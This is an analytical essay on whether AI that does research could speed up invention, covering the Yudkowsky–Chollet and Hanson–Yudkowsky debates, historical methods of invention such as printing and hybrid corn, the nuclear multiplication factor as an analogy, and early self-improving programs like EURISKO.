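The economists ask whether an invention makes inventing easier, and Yudkowsky asks whether it changes whatever does the inventing. The two ideas can be combined by ranking inventions by how deeply they change the inventing process.

| Rung | What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | What people can use | Reading glasses | How people make and discover things |
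| Production tool | How people make things | An industrial robot | How people find new designs |
| Research tool | What researchers can see, test or calculate | A microscope | How researchers train and work together |
| Research institution | How researchers train, share results and check them | A university | The brains of the researchers |
| Researcher | Who or what has the ideas | An AI able to do research | Perhaps the equipment, the experiments and the goals |

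Methods of invention start at the third rung, and Yudkowsky's argument is about the fifth. A higher rung doesn't mean a larger effect. Electricity is on the two lowest rungs, but it changed the world more than most laboratory instruments have.

An object's rung depends on how it is used. A ground glass lens is a product in reading glasses and a research tool in a microscope. Reading glasses also help ageing scholars keep working, so even a simple product can add a little to research.

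Universities are a clearer case. Cockburn and colleagues, following the economic historian Joel Mokyr, count them among the methods of invention, although they are a way of organising people rather than a device. Universities changed what researchers know at 25 and whom they can argue with, but not the kind of brain they are born with.

A larger population has no place on the ladder, because it adds inventors without changing them. In Yudkowsky's terms, it adds resources to the search. He accepted that farming had affected the meta level in this sense, since it allowed perhaps a hundred times as many people to live, even if poor nutrition made each of them think slightly worse. Depth on the ladder is therefore separate from the number of inventors, and Kremer's model requires only a larger number. AI could change both at once, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as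 its computers allow.

A drug that let chemists concentrate for twice as long would belong on the top rung because it would change the researcher, but it might well do less for science than the university did. The chemists could spend the extra hours looking for a better drug, which would close the loop that Yudkowsky describes. But the loop might not run for long, because every drug would have to work on a brain that nobody designed and few people understand, and each new generation would have to take the drugs too.

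A trained AI model can occupy almost any rung. It is a product when someone uses it to write a birthday poem, a research tool when it predicts which molecules are worth testing, and a researcher when it chooses the question, plans the experiments and interprets the results. But Yudkowsky's argument applies only when AI systems do a large part of the work of designing better AI systems. If a model did excellent work in chemistry for decades while people designed all its successors, the human brain would remain the protected level.

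### Whether the brain has stayed the same

Yudkowsky's claim that the brain remained "untouched" throughout history is too strong if taken literally. A reader of the original essay objected that brains rewire themselves all the time, and asked which part was protected. Blind people can learn to echolocate and use their visual cortex to read Braille, and taxi drivers develop a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

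The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a related point in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He observed that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would have known a single language of perhaps 5,000 words and never learned to read. He added that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence at all. Yudkowsky quoted Chollet at length and answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

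Yudkowsky replied that a brain may need a certain environment even if that environment doesn't contain the intelligence. The visual cortex develops properly only if a child sees light, because evolution could rely on light being there. That doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. He also stressed that every newborn has to start learning from nothing, whereas software can be copied with everything it has learned.

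This supports a narrower version of the premise. People have not redesigned the brain that a child is born with, and what an adult learns does not alter it. But discoveries come from adults, and schooling has transformed what adults can do. So Yudkowsky's picture of designers working at a constant rate doesn't follow from babies having stayed the same. He argued that the brain matters far more than the scientific method, because chimpanzees wouldn't get far if they were told to test their ideas by experiment. That shows that science needs a human brain. Chollet's example of isolated children suggests that a human brain needs a culture just as much, but neither example shows how much brains and culture each contribute to the speed of discovery.

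### Whether the inventor is a brain or a society

Chollet's larger argument was that inventions come from civilization as a whole rather than from single brains. In his view, most human intelligence is in books, tools, institutions and other people, and an individual brain is one module in that system. Building an AI from scratch takes far more knowledge than any brain holds, so no individual could do it, and an AI could not build a better AI alone either. The system has been improving itself for a very long time, so he argued that better brains would not change its character any more than earlier aids to thought did.

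He argued that if the brain were what mattered, people with the highest IQs should have extraordinary power over the world, and they mostly don't. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains share one design and differ only slightly in size and quality. He added that the achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to whether any primate could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky is right that differences among people cannot set a limit for machines, but that is no reason to expect machines to go far beyond the human range.

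Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed this use of the theorem, though he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay. Yudkowsky explained what was wrong with it by using coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience instead: after M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

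(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a one-in-six chance. Within a few hundred tosses it does nearly as well as the fixed rule on that coin, and it also works on coins with any other bias. No rule can predict every conceivable sequence, but the real world contains patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. One designer can be more general than another in this sense.

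Yudkowsky's main evidence against the social view came from games. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself, took three days to surpass all the knowledge of the game that people had built up over many generations. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that many brains connected only by speech and writing combine inefficiently.

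Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Go has fixed rules and an exact score, so a computer can generate unlimited experience for itself, while most sciences have to wait for results from experiments or observations. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and the wider problems that people solve, but he did not show that self-play would work for those problems. Kasparov had also learned from generations of chess players before he played alone, and AlphaGo Zero was the product of a large engineering culture.

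Chollet and Yudkowsky were closer on recent science than the tone of their exchange suggests. Chollet held that science advances roughly linearly even though investment in it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky pointed to world GDP and called this absurd as a description of 10,000 years of history, but he broadly accepted it for recent decades. He blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hamper a single unified AI. Interviewed in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepted that self-improvement is real and that any problem-solving process can go faster, but he thinks speeding up one part just makes another the bottleneck.

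People still disagree about whether the human brain is what holds everything else back. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments, and he guessed that they might make progress 50 times as fast. Even on that guess, 95% of the extra speed would be lost while the researchers waited for other things, but a fifty-fold increase would still be an enormous change.

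If society is the inventor, the meta level was never protected, because people have repeatedly rebuilt it with writing, universities and computers. Yudkowsky then cannot say that history contains no case of a designer redesigning itself, but he can still say that one component has never changed and that nobody has seen what happens when it does. Meyer, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, reports an argument by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas that every earlier explosion of intelligence was social, from larger primate groups to language, writing and law. On that account, the next one would come from people and AI systems working together, and it could still be fast.

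### What would stay fixed in an AI

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote about an AI that understood its own source code and rewrote it. Software of that time often fit this description. Bontadini and colleagues contrast machine learning with handcrafted programs such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Programmers coded Deep Blue's knowledge by hand with help from grandmasters. A machine learning system extracts its knowledge from data during training, which produces a huge set of numbers that nobody wrote and even its makers can barely interpret.

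A system like this cannot easily improve itself by editing its own code, because little of its ability is in the code. It can help design the next system by proposing a better training method or preparing better data. The process that produces its successor has many parts, including the training algorithm, text written by people, chips from human-built factories and the staff who decide what to train for. At first sight, most of the meta level is still protected.

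The reply is that each of these parts can be changed. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, lists hardware, learning, code and the system of goals as levels at which an AI could improve. He expects diminishing returns at every level, but argues that many small gains across them could add up to a mild form of superintelligence, even without recursive self-improvement. If so, protection is a matter of degree, and it weakens as AI systems take over more of the work on training methods, data and chips. As long as people choose the goals and judge the results, they still do some of the designing, with brains that nobody has redesigned.

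Chips limit how much thinking an AI can do and how many experiments it can run, and a new chip factory takes years to build. But chips do not decide what the next system will look like, so on Yudkowsky's definition they would not count as a protected meta level even if their design never changed. An AI might therefore have no protected level left and still improve slowly.

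## Earlier inventions that changed how inventing is done

People have changed the way they invent many times, and some of these changes are thousands of years old. If one of them permanently sped up growth, there is a precedent for AI that does research. If none did, either such changes matter less than Yudkowsky thought, or AI would be a deeper change than any of them. The best-known cases are writing, printing, the contacts between scholars and craftsmen before the Industrial Revolution, machine tools, hybrid corn and the industrial research laboratory. Economists have good numbers only for printing and hybrid corn.

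### Writing

Writing changed how people store what they know. Someone who works out a calendar can pass it on to people they will never meet, and a later reader can correct it without rediscovering it. Improvements can therefore build on each other, but nobody has measured how much writing sped up invention.

The oldest known texts, from Mesopotamia, are about 5,000 years old, and the first farms are roughly twice as old. Hanson's growth formulas have no separate mode for writing, which arrived during the farming era.

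A modest effect would be impossible to see, though. Output grew by about 0.05% a year between the start of farming and 1820. If writing had doubled this to 0.1%, the world's output after a century would have been only 5% higher than without writing, far less than the likely error in any ancient population count. After a thousand years the gap would have been 65%, which good data might just reveal. The record therefore rules out a hundredfold acceleration on the scale of Hanson's transitions, but not a doubling of the growth rate.

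### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Over the next 50 years, printers opened presses in 205 European cities, and the price of books fell by two-thirds. This made it cheaper to learn what other people already knew. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, cites Mokyr's view that innovation depends on the cost of access to existing knowledge, and that few inventions lowered that cost as much as the press did.

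Economists who looked for the effect in national productivity and income per person had found none. The economic historian Gregory Clark called it "unmeasurably small" because books were a tiny part of the economy, and Mokyr also thought the aggregate effect was small. Income per person may have been the wrong measure, since in a Malthusian world extra output mostly goes to feeding a larger population.

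Dittmar instead compared the population growth of cities that had a press by 1500 with that of other cities, allowing for differences in size, location and political institutions, and for whether they had a university. He used population because there are few records of city incomes from the period. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually came because its trade was doing well. The results are in log points, the difference between two natural logarithms. A lead of 0.19 log points means a printing city ended up e^0.19, or about 1.21, times as large as it would have been had it grown like similar cities.

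| Period and method | Lead of early printing cities, in log points | Extra size at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500, direct comparison | 0.07 (not significant) | 7% |
| 1500–1600, direct comparison | 0.19 | 21% |
| 1500–1700, direct comparison | 0.26 | 30% |
| 1500–1800, direct comparison | 0.30 | 35% |
| 1500–1600, using distance from Mainz | 0.58 | 78% |

The first row tests whether printers moved to cities that were already booming. Most presses opened late in that century, so a large lead would have suggested that they had. Printers might still have picked cities with good prospects, which the last row addresses. Casting metal type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. The mixture was a trade secret, and nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned it from Gutenberg's circle or from former apprentices. Presses spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities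 were more likely to get one early for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Before printing, a city's distance from Mainz had no significant connection with its growth or with whether it had a university. Dittmar therefore used only the differences in adoption that distance from Mainz predicts, and the estimated effect tripled. He found no significant effect when he repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg.

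The larger estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.29 log points and a 95% range from about 1% extra size to more than 200%. The smaller estimate is more precise but more open to the objection that printers chose cities that were likely to grow anyway. Both estimates are positive, which is good reason to think that presses helped cities to grow, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

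Dittmar's estimates of how much printing made cities grow are weaker evidence that it sped up invention. Almost all of the benefit went to ports. He estimates that a press made a port about four times as large by 1600 as it would otherwise have been, though only 16 ports in the sample had one. The inland gain was small and could have been chance. He attributes the difference to commerce. Printers sold textbooks of commercial arithmetic, and the first published account of double-entry bookkeeping came out in 1494. Such books produced better merchants, who could do most with their new skills where transport by water was cheap. Print probably did less for industrial techniques, which mostly spread when skilled workers moved. But printers' workshops did bring scholars, merchants and mechanics together in a business for the first time.

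Printing did little to improve printing technology, which barely changed between 1500 and 1800. The first known published instructions for casting type date from 1540, ninety years after Gutenberg. The press also helped spread the Reformation, and the religious wars that followed emptied many German printing cities.

Almost two-thirds of the lead that printing cities built up over three centuries came in the first century. This looks more like a jump in city size, spread over a few generations, than a lasting rise in the growth rate. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth from 1500 to 1600, assuming that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of the others. The average city grew by only about 0.3% a year, so even the higher share amounts to slow growth.

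### Savants and craftsmen

Mokyr argues that networks connecting *savants*, who studied nature, with craftsmen, who made things, played a large role in the Industrial Revolution. Craftsmen could now learn from savants why a machine wasted fuel, and savants could learn from craftsmen which problems were worth explaining. Before James Watt improved the steam engine, for example, he made instruments for the University of Glasgow, where he knew Joseph Black, a chemist who studied heat.

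The networks' success could also help them grow. New industries paid for more engineers and instruments, and cheaper travel and printing brought more people into contact. Hanson's count of scientific journals comes closest to measuring how fast the networks grew, but nobody knows how many inventions these contacts made possible.

These networks are the best candidate among the six for a change in inventing that altered world growth, because they formed just before the Industrial Revolution, the one break that almost everyone accepts. But historians have also credited cheap coal, high wages, colonial trade and secure property rights, which were present in the same place at about the same time. With only one Industrial Revolution to study, historians can't vary one cause while holding the others fixed.

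### Machine tools

Machine tools, such as lathes, are powered machines that cut or shape metal. They help turn a design into a working object. According to *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983), Watt's engine would probably have failed without John Wilkinson's new boring machine, which could make a cylinder round enough for the engine to run efficiently. Before then, nearly all machinery was wooden. Within a few decades English toolmakers had developed the modern lathe, the planer, the shaper and a machine for cutting gears.

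Several technologies helped advance each other in those decades. Steam engines gave ironmasters the power to produce more iron, and building the engines increased demand for it. Machine tools made the extra iron more useful because they could cut it accurately. They also make parts for other machine tools, so a more accurate lathe can help build an even more accurate one. Of the six cases, this is the closest to Hanson's imaginary company that makes tools for improving tools.

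The classic study of the machine tool industry is Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, picks out two of its ideas. One is technological convergence, in which industries with very different products come to depend on similar techniques. Guns and sewing machines, for instance, both need accurately cut metal parts. The other is a shared pool of knowledge, which competing toolmakers build up as they solve problems for one customer after another. Carlsson traces how techniques spread between industries in the United States. Gunsmiths developed methods for making interchangeable parts, which were later adopted by makers of clocks, sewing machines, typewriters, locomotives and bicycles, and then by carmakers. Carmakers in turn developed tougher steels and better lubrication, which toolmakers could use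 in their own machines.

It is hard to say how much any of this sped up invention. *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910* (McDougall, 1966) described a formidable shortage of data for the American industry, and output is much easier to count than ideas. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) explains that economic historians often measure invention in the industry by patents, while business historians often use the records of individual firms. Some effects on production are clear. When Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, the time needed to assemble a Model T fell from a day and a half to an hour and a half, but new cars still took people time to design.

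Machine tools were used to make better machine tools, but this never led to runaway progress. Most types kept the same basic design from 1850 to 1914, while toolmakers improved them through many small changes. *The Machine Tool Industry Problems and Prospects in an International Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) describes more than a century of evolutionary progress. One reason is that machine tools can't design their own replacements, so each improvement had to wait for a person to think of it. Another is that new industries' needs seem to have driven progress more than new technical possibilities did. A toolmaker had little reason to build a much faster machine until a customer like Ford needed one.

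### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, Griliches's example of a method of invention, remains the best-documented case. According to Cockburn and colleagues, breeders had previously concentrated on better ways of self-fertilising corn, which produced ever more specialised varieties. Hybrid breeders instead cross genetically different lines, because the offspring can be stronger than either parent. In the double cross, which D. F. Jones introduced in 1918, they cross four inbred lines in two pairs and then cross the offspring of the two pairs.

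Breeders had to develop hybrid corn separately for each locality, because a hybrid that did well in Iowa might fail in Alabama, where the growing season, insects and diseases were different. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) makes this point in defence of southern farmers, who had a reputation for being slow to change. Good hybrids for the Corn Belt came out in the early 1930s, but most of the South had none until the mid-1940s, because seed companies went first to the places where they expected the largest profits.

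For each area, Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids:

share at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)).

K is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a sets the starting date. Hybrids take about four years to go from 12% to 88% of their ceiling when b is 1, and about eight when b is 0.5. Adoption looks explosive in the lower half of the curve, but it always levels off. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was growing hybrids, which left little room for further growth.

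Hybrids yielded 15–20% more than the older varieties, and the percentage gain was similar everywhere. This was again a jump in level, though breeders could still produce better hybrids. The gain supported further breeding mainly because seed profits could pay for it; the corn itself did not improve the method. Breeders later used similar ideas on other crops. Evenson and Kislev (2005) studied the Green Revolution, which brought high-yielding wheat and rice to poorer countries, using a model that treats research as a search for better varieties.

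Griliches measured how quickly farmers adopted the method's results, not how much easier the method made breeding. The method's effect on national growth was bound to be small in any case. If a crop makes up 1% of an economy, a 20% rise in its yield adds 0.2% to total output, and that gain arrives over many years as farmers adopt the new varieties.

### The industrial research laboratory

Thomas Edison opened a laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876, and General Electric opened its research laboratory in 1900. German dye makers had already begun to hire university chemists. These firms made invention a salaried job that they could plan, divide among specialists and expand when it was profitable. A chemist could spend years on one reaction while colleagues worked on the equipment and the patents. The industrial laboratory therefore changed how people organise research, as the university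 had.

An industrial laboratory's success could fund its expansion, because a profitable discovery allowed the firm to hire more researchers. Laboratories also produced instruments and materials that other laboratories used. Yet American income per person kept growing at its usual rate of about 2% a year while industrial research expanded vastly from a handful of laboratories. If laboratories had made research across the whole economy steadily more productive, and nothing had offset the gains, growth should have sped up.

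Something was probably working against the laboratories, as the growing research effort behind Moore's law suggests. Steady growth of 2% could therefore mean either that laboratories made little difference or that they prevented a decline. Philippon's finding that productivity began to rise in larger steps around 1930 would fit a real effect from laboratories, but the spread of electricity through factories in the preceding decades could also explain it.

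### Hanson's test of Yudkowsky's ranking

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a blog post from the first round of their argument, Hanson (2008) used the history of growth against Yudkowsky more directly. He read Yudkowsky as ranking innovations by how close they come to the designer. New designing processes rank first, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, and an AI that can redesign itself. Improvements to a process rank second, such as cells and sex in biology or writing and science among people. Ordinary products that make other products possible rank last. Hanson found no theoretical argument for this ranking in Yudkowsky's essay, but he thought it implied that the largest rises in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, much smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science, and hardly any with anything else.

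Hanson first tried the fossil record. One source he consulted lists five dramatic events: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, threadlike bacteria at 3.5 billion, cells with a nucleus at 1.8 billion, perhaps sexual reproduction at 1.1 billion, and animals at 0.6 billion. About two of the five belong to the second level and none to the first. The arrival of human culture is much less noticeable. Hanson admitted that fossils are a poor record of such changes. A reader added that human arrival did have a noticeable effect, since many large North American animals vanished at about the time people arrived. The list also can't show how natural selection affected the pace of change, because there are no clear fossils from before the first cells.

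The later evidence seemed better to him. The last three great transitions were the first humans, farming and industry, and by his measure growth sped up by a similar factor in each. If changes closest to the designer mattered most, the first humans should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, because only the first transition brought a new designer.

This part of the test is weaker than it looks, because the figures for the earliest humans are so poor that the size of the first transition is almost unknown. The transitions to farming and industry are a better objection, because world growth accelerated enormously with each and, as far as anyone knows, neither involved a change in the brain.

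Hanson also thought Yudkowsky was taking sides in old disputes about what caused these transitions. He said he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment. He thought it implausible that writing caused the shift to farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He thought instead that people slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live in one place. Other scholars attribute the shift to the warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age or to the pressure of growing populations.

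Hanson thought scientific thinking was no better an explanation of industry, because it had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful. He guessed that the key was the formation of networks of specialists who worked rather like scientists. These networks could form only once the farming economy was large and dense enough to support them.

Hanson's guess is close to Mokyr's account, and it partly supports Yudkowsky. If Hanson is right, one of the two largest accelerations on record came from a change in how people invent, the formation of a network of specialists. On his account, though, the change was not to the brain, and population growth had made it possible.

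He accepted that, other things being equal, innovations closer to the designer are probably stronger, but he denied that the link was tight enough to support a forecast. An AI with full power to rewrite itself might not have "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes", so gaining that power might not be a dramatic event. Similarly, people can read and edit the human genome, but editing it is far easier than knowing which changes would make someone a better scientist. An AI could test its changes much faster than a geneticist could, but it would still have to find changes that helped.

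Hanson also thought the two of them disagreed less than it seemed. His estimate was for whatever large innovation came next, and neither had claimed that this would be an AI able to redesign itself.

### Yudkowsky's cascades

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had read too much into his words. He said he had never claimed that writing caused farming, and hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation when he wrote the essay. Hanson replied that if past accelerations had nothing to do with changes to the meta level, there was little reason to expect the next such change to cause an acceleration.

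Yudkowsky (2008) gave a fuller answer that November in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which used the word *cascade* for a chain in which one change makes a different one possible. Farmers stay in one place and harvest every year, so they trade regularly. Regular trade leads to records of debts, which lead to writing. Farming also produces surpluses, which support cities, where some people can specialise. In this account, farming changed how people invented indirectly, and the pace of history picked up because of writing and specialists.

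He suggested that human intelligence had arisen in the same way. Our ancestors got better at predicting each other, which may have helped them understand themselves, and that may have made language possible. Language brought politics, and politics favoured cleverness. Evolution need not have sped up for this to happen. "We fell up the stairs", as he put it. He admitted he was guessing and said fossils can't show the order of events.

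The idea of a cascade answers Hanson's point about farming, but it weakens the original argument. If an ordinary product like farming can set off a chain of changes that transforms invention, the size of an innovation's effect depends on what it leads to, and its closeness to the designer is a poor guide to that size. Yudkowsky himself thought it very difficult to predict which changes will cascade.

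As it stands, the theory can't be tested. It doesn't fix the order of events or limit how long a cascade may take, and several thousand years passed between the first farms and the first texts. In his first response to Hanson, Yudkowsky had farming lead to tax collectors, governments, cities and finally writing. The later version goes through trade and debt. Both are plausible, and it is hard to think of a discovery that would have contradicted either one.

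Parts of the story could be tested separately. If writing was what mattered, regions that had it should have grown faster afterwards than similar farming regions that didn't. A researcher could test this much as Dittmar did with presses, perhaps using radiocarbon dates to estimate population, though ancient writing has no equivalent of the distance from Mainz. The Inca, however, ran a large empire with specialists but apparently without written texts. Their officials kept records on knotted cords, which seem to have held mostly numbers. This fits the idea that large states need records, but suggests they don't need writing.

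Yudkowsky also doubted that a hundred times as many people would produce a hundred times as much useful thinking, especially before writing existed. He guessed that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject achieves more than a hundred farmers who occasionally think about it. In Kremer's model, by contrast, every person has the same chance of a useful idea. If Kremer is right, growth should already have been speeding up in the millennia before writing as the number of farmers rose, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that most of the acceleration came later. Good population figures for those millennia could help to decide between them, but the available figures are too poor.

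### Why most of them left so little trace

All six cases changed how people invent, though none changed the brain a researcher is born with. Methods of invention go back at least to writing. Only the networks of savants and craftsmen and the early machine tools coincide with a break in world growth. Printing affected cities, but no one has found an effect in national figures. Writing, hybrid corn and the research laboratory had no clear effect on total growth.

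Part of the explanation is that a new method affects only a small part of the economy at first and takes decades or centuries to spread, a delay much like the one Bontadini and colleagues describe for steam.

These methods also could not be applied to themselves for long. Yudkowsky uses *insight* for a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, which is very close to a method of invention. His example is Newton's calculus. Mathematicians found a great many uses for it, but they couldn't repeat what Newton had done and get a calculus twice as powerful. One insight often led to another, but each had to be a new idea. Similarly, the double cross produced many kinds of corn but no better double cross. Machine tools came closest to working on themselves, but people still had to produce every design.

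New methods of invention may also have arrived just often enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. In that case, growth stayed steady because of these methods and would have slowed without them. AI could then be the next in the series, and might only keep growth at about 2% a year. For AI to raise growth above that rate, its gains would have to lead to further gains faster than the problems get harder, and none of the six methods did this for long without more people or more money.

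## Computers that help to build better computers

Computers look like the best candidate for an invention that improves itself. Engineers use them to design faster computers, and programmers use software to write better software. If such a loop were enough to start runaway growth, the growth should have begun decades ago. A loop's effect depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces, so a loop can exist and still change very little.

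### The multiplication factor

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* borrows a number for this process from the first nuclear reactor, a pile of layered uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and others split more atoms. The *multiplication factor* k is the average number of further splits that each split causes.

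Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, his team began pulling out the last control rod in steps. The rod was a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. In the afternoon they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold.

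In that run k was 1.0006, and at that value the reaction takes about 1,155 rounds to double. If k had been 0.9994, each chain would have died out. For any k below 1, the average number of splits in a chain, including the first, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k),

which comes to about 1,670 for 0.9994. This is why the radiation levelled off at first. Stray neutrons kept starting new chains, but every chain came to an end.

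For inventions, k is the average number of further improvements of the same size that one improvement leads to. The table shows the total gain when the first improvement adds 20 points.

| k | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 24 | 24.8 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 38 | 54 | 130 | 199 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 20 | 42 | 66 | 319 | 23,300 |

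After three rounds, a process with a k of 0.9 looks much like one with a k of 1.1, although the process with the lower k will never gain more than 200 points in total. A short run of successful improvements is therefore poor evidence that k is above 1. Even a k of 1.1 produces only exponential growth if k stays constant and every round takes the same amount of time.

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because uranium atoms are all alike, while nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. For inventions, k is therefore an average over very different discoveries. A reader added that Fermi's theory was precise enough to predict the layer at which the pile would go critical, and that Yudkowsky had no such model of AI.

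### A compiler run on itself

The top row of the table is Yudkowsky's example of an optimising compiler, which translates code into fast machine instructions. When programmers run the compiler on its own code, they get a faster compiler that translates code exactly as the old one did, so a second pass produces the same compiler again. The example is much like Yampolskiy's program that speeds up its own code until there is nothing left to gain.

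Yudkowsky allowed for an exception, in which there are so many possible speed-ups that the compiler runs out of time before finding them all. A faster compiler would then find more of them in the same time. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, it gets 20% more searching done on the next pass, and the new version is 24% faster than the original. The version after that is 24.8% faster, and the total gain approaches 25%. Here k is 0.2, because each gain leads to another that is a fifth as large. Yudkowsky admitted that the example unrealistically assumes that extra searching always brings a proportional gain in speed.

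### One-off, weak and sustained feedback

In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguished kinds of feedback with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest too. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. This is one-off feedback, like the ordinary compiler's single gain in speed.

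If the friend instead invests 0.1% of everything he earns, including the interest, the feedback is sustained but very weak. Strong, sustained feedback needs much more reinvestment. If someone holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holding grows by 4% a year and doubles in about 18 years.

Yudkowsky tests for strong feedback between wealth and earning power by imagining that someone unexpectedly receives $10,000. A person who invests half of any windfall would buy $5,000 of bonds and earn an extra $250 a year at 5%. A person who invests 0.1% would earn an extra 50 cents a year. Someone who buys exactly $100 of bonds every year would buy no more than before, so their wealth doesn't feed back strongly into their earning power, even though their income rises steadily. We can apply the same test to technology by asking how much faster the next improvement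 would come if someone gave the inventors a better product.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called EURISKO that could change far more of itself than a compiler can. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. The program, which Lenat (1983) describes in *EURISKO*, used heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. For example, if a list of tasks grew to more than four times the average length, the program tried to split it into about three pieces. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so it could use one heuristic to rewrite another. It could also create new kinds of "slots", the labelled fields that held its knowledge. Lenat stored the main control loop in the same form so that the program could rewrite that too, but its attempts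 always resulted in bugs.

Finding better heuristics was hard as well. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had found mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code. For example, it could take the definition of a set of sets, replace "set" with "list", and get another meaningful concept. This worked because the programming language Lisp can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two. Heuristics were much longer, sometimes with more than a page of code in a single slot, and changing them almost always made them useless. Over about six years, Lenat divided them into more and more slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. EURISKO began to produce a high proportion of good new heuristics only after this change.

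Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also report that this kind of learning was much harder than it had first seemed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines very close, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. EURISKO suggested some new slots itself, but much of the gain in its ability to improve itself came from a person redesigning the language it worked in.

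EURISKO's best-known success was winning the 1981 national championship of a war game called Traveller. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, players met in San Mateo, California, over the 4 July weekend, each with a fleet of spaceships designed on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. Lenat had added 146 concepts from the game to EURISKO by hand, and the program had used 1,300 hours of computing time to simulate battles and learn from them. Most of the other players brought about 20 huge ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost 15 ships and its opponent lost 5, leaving EURISKO with 81 ships against 15.

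Every 12 hours or so, Lenat went through EURISKO's new heuristics, deleting bad ones and rewarding ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. We therefore can't tell from the tournament how far EURISKO would have got without him. Many of its new design rules also applied only to that year's version of the game, so they made its fleets much better but did little to help it find heuristics for anything else.

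Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, disagree about why EURISKO stalled. Yudkowsky thought that it lacked insight and changed its heuristics either blindly or by simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others. Lenat, who built EURISKO, concluded that it knew too little, and he started Cyc, a project whose staff entered everyday knowledge by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible and argued that if knowledge matters more than design, an AI that redesigns itself is less likely to improve explosively.

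Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless because typing in statements did not give a computer any understanding of the world. Language models have since supported part of each view. They depend on vast amounts of human knowledge, as Lenat and Hanson expected, but they learn it from text instead of having people enter it fact by fact.

### Engelbart's tools for making tools

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, proposed using computers to help people think. He wanted a team of people to use each generation of tools to build the next. Six years later, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

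In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company that makes tools for improving tools, and he described Engelbart as the person who had come closest to running one. Engelbart understood the potential of computers years before most people, and he had a skilled team. Hanson asked why the team hadn't raced ahead of the rest of the world. It hadn't even become radically more productive at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

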